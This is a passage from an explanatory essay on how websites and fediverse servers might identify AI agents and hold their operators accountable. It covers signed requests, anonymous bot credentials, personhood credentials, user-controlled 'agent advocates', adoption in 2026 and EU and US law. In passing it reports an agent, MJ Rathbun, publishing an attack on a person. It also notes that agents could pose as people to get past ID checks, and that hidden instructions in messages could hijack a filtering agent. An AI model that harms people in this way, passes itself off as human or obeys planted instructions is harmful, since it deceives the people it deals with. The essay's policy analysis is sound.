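Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" and that an agent can abandon its address and set up another. They also advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. They want a site to be able to recognize an honest bot when it returns, much as authentication lets an email provider recognize a domain.

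### Anonymous credentials for bots

Some engineers fear that websites will use even this much identification to shut out particular bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an organization called an anchor vet each bot and give it an endorsement. The anchor might require proof that the operator is a registered company, or a payment of $100. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove one fact without revealing others, to show a website that it has a valid endorsement. In return, it gets a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The credential reveals nothing about the bot except which anchor vetted it.

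An administrator could use this to limit how many sign-ups each bot attempts. She could still suspend an account that misbehaved, but she couldn't use the credential to find out who was behind it or whether the same bot later came back. The anchor couldn't tell her either, because the system prevents it from linking an endorsement to later visits. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limitation in exchange for anonymity, and say their system can't support blocklists of individual bots or audits of their behavior.

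At its July 2026 meeting, the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for each of the two proposals. By September the working group had adopted the signature draft as its own document.

### Certifying people instead

Unlike these systems, which all mark agents, *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes to certify people and leave agents unmarked. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without giving their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records, and the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

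A credential like this would have helped aphyr tell whether an applicant was human. It would also make a ban harder to evade, because a person can't use the same credential to get a second pseudonym on the same server. But the person's pseudonyms on different servers can't be linked, so someone banned from one server could in principle move to another and misbehave again, on each of the fediverse's 20,000 servers.

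Personhood credentials would not have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, since the agent never claimed to be human. But Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use a credential to vouch for an agent. The person would stay anonymous but could lose access to the server if the agent behaved badly. This modest form of accountability works only if the server turns away agents that nobody has vouched for and people don't sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues also warn that some people might have trouble getting a credential and that issuers could gain too much power.

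### Agents that filter for their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that if large platforms control the agents through which people use the internet, those agents will increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave a platform. They propose "agent advocates" that users control instead. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

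Filtering would be a natural job for such an agent. A killfile or a Bayesian filter compares names and words, but a language model can follow an instruction such as "show me paid offers related to my research and hide appeals for money". It could have reduced Sebo's forty emails to a short list, even though each was different, and still shown Shevlin the one he wanted. Users would get much of what Masnick hoped for from competing filters without having to write rules or find a labeler. Bluesky and the fediverse suit such agents because they already let independent programs read posts on a user's behalf.

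An agent advocate would itself need protection, since a sender can hide instructions for it inside a message. It would also do little for administrators, who would still have to review sign-ups. It couldn't have stopped other people from believing the attack on Shambaugh, although it might have found the post sooner.

Some efforts to identify bots could also shut out software that reads for one person, if websites refuse every automated visitor without an approved signature. Rescorla and Barnes had a similar concern about discrimination, and their anonymous credentials would make it harder for a site to single out one user's agent.

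### Operators who refuse and servers that can't check

| System | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can withdraw it | What a server learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Host or registry | Whoever the agent contacts | Host or registry | Whatever the record contains |
| Delegation token | User's identity provider | The website | User or provider | The agent and its user |
| Signed request | The agent's operator | The website or a service in front of it | The operator | The web address of the key |
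| Anonymous bot credential | An anchor, then the website | The website or its partner | The anchor, by refusing to endorse the bot again | Which anchor vetted the bot |
| Personhood credential | Government or other issuer | The website | The issuer | That the holder is a person |

Shambaugh pointed out that the big AI companies' safeguards don't apply to open models running on people's own computers. The proposed identification systems can in principle apply to agents built on these models, because South and colleagues' framework can cover software on a user's own device, and anyone with a web address can publish a key. But the person running the agent can also leave the identifier out.

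Chan and colleagues expect demand to solve part of this problem. As agents take on more important work, the businesses that deal with them will want more information and can insist on an ID. They concede that this is harder for services that also deal with people. For example, if a fediverse server refuses agents that have no ID, an agent can apply as a person. Meunier and Major add that most web requests carry no signature, so an administrator can learn nothing about the sender from a missing one. Rejecting every unsigned sign-up would turn away nearly everybody.

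Partial adoption could still save administrators work. If 40 of the 60 agents that applied to a server each day signed their requests, software could apply the server's policy to those 40, and the administrator would have to find only the other 20. But if most servers used signatures mainly to refuse agents, the agents' operators would soon have a reason to stop signing.

Publishing owners' names would expose them to harassment, and some people have good reasons to run an agent anonymously. Shambaugh himself found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator and kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. One compromise is for the host to know the owner's name and reveal it only when the law requires. That would protect owners from harassment while still letting a court identify them. This arrangement doesn't work for an agent without a host, and the host's records could leak.

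Small servers would need help to check signatures safely. The check is automatic, but the server first has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger chose. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the file's size, how long the server waits for it and which addresses the server may contact, because an attacker could otherwise overload the server or reach private machines behind it. A volunteer who runs a server would depend on Mastodon's developers to build in these limits, or on a company such as Cloudflare to check signatures before requests arrive.

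Small servers are also unlikely to vet bots themselves. Rescorla and Barnes expect that bots would not register with a small site, whereas a large company that delivers pages for many websites could run its own vetting. The small site would then have to accept a larger organization's judgement of which bots deserve access, as small email providers already do with Spamhaus.

### Adoption in 2026

The IETF group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but in September the signature protocol was still a draft. Companies have already started using it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Meunier and Major mention systems that still send an older version of the signature information. There appears to be no public figure for the share of agents that sign. No fediverse server seems to have announced that it checks signatures at sign-up,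 not even Toot Wales, which asks agents to name an owner.

Other systems are at an earlier stage. *AICID* was an early test version in June. In April, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that develops digital credentials watched a demonstration of a new standard for agents' identity and delegation. At the same meeting, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026), the group banned bots from its own mailing list. It found a simple ban more practical for the time being.

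### What the law asks of operators and servers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. This duty also covers free and open-source systems, many of which are exempt from the act's other rules. The provider of an agent at iLands is probably the company. The provider is less clear when a hobbyist combines a free program with models from several companies.

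The duty would not have helped Shambaugh, because it concerns whether people know they are dealing with an AI, and MJ Rathbun did not hide that. Article 50 does not require an agent to name its owner. California's bot law is narrower still, since it bans hiding a bot's nature only when the purpose is to sell something or influence a vote.

In the United States, the more relevant law is defamation. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's email and network addresses, though these might not identify a person. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects GitHub from liability for what its users publish. It still seems to be an open question how much care the law requires of an operator who lets an agent publish without reading its posts.

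Servers have more definite duties in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services of any size to accept reports of illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. It exempts small businesses from many of the additional rules for online platforms. It is less certain whether the Act covers a server that volunteers run for free. An agent's illegal post creates the same work for an administrator as a person's, whether or not anyone can identify the agent's operator.

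A newer proposal, the EU KIDS Act, could add much more work. Hof argues that the European Commission wrote it as if a single company controlled each network's servers, sign-up, apps and recommendations. On the fediverse, different people control these, and he thinks they cannot comply. In November, most of the fediverse's main organizations, including Mastodon and Framasoft, asked lawmakers to remove several provisions, among them mandatory parent accounts and restrictions on minors' contact with new people. IFTAS took no position on the policy itself but asked for exemptions for small nonprofits and volunteer-run servers, and for legal protection for people who maintain open-source software.

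Hof has followed and supported the fediverse for years, and children can meet harmful strangers on a volunteer's server as easily as on a company's. But his criticism would apply equally to a law that made "the platform" responsible for AI agents. The administrator of a small server can't change an agent's instructions and may not know who can. Exempting small servers would spare their administrators a duty they can't fulfill, but it would also give people who run harmful agents a reason to look for exempt servers, much as Portal Kombat looked for unattended ones.
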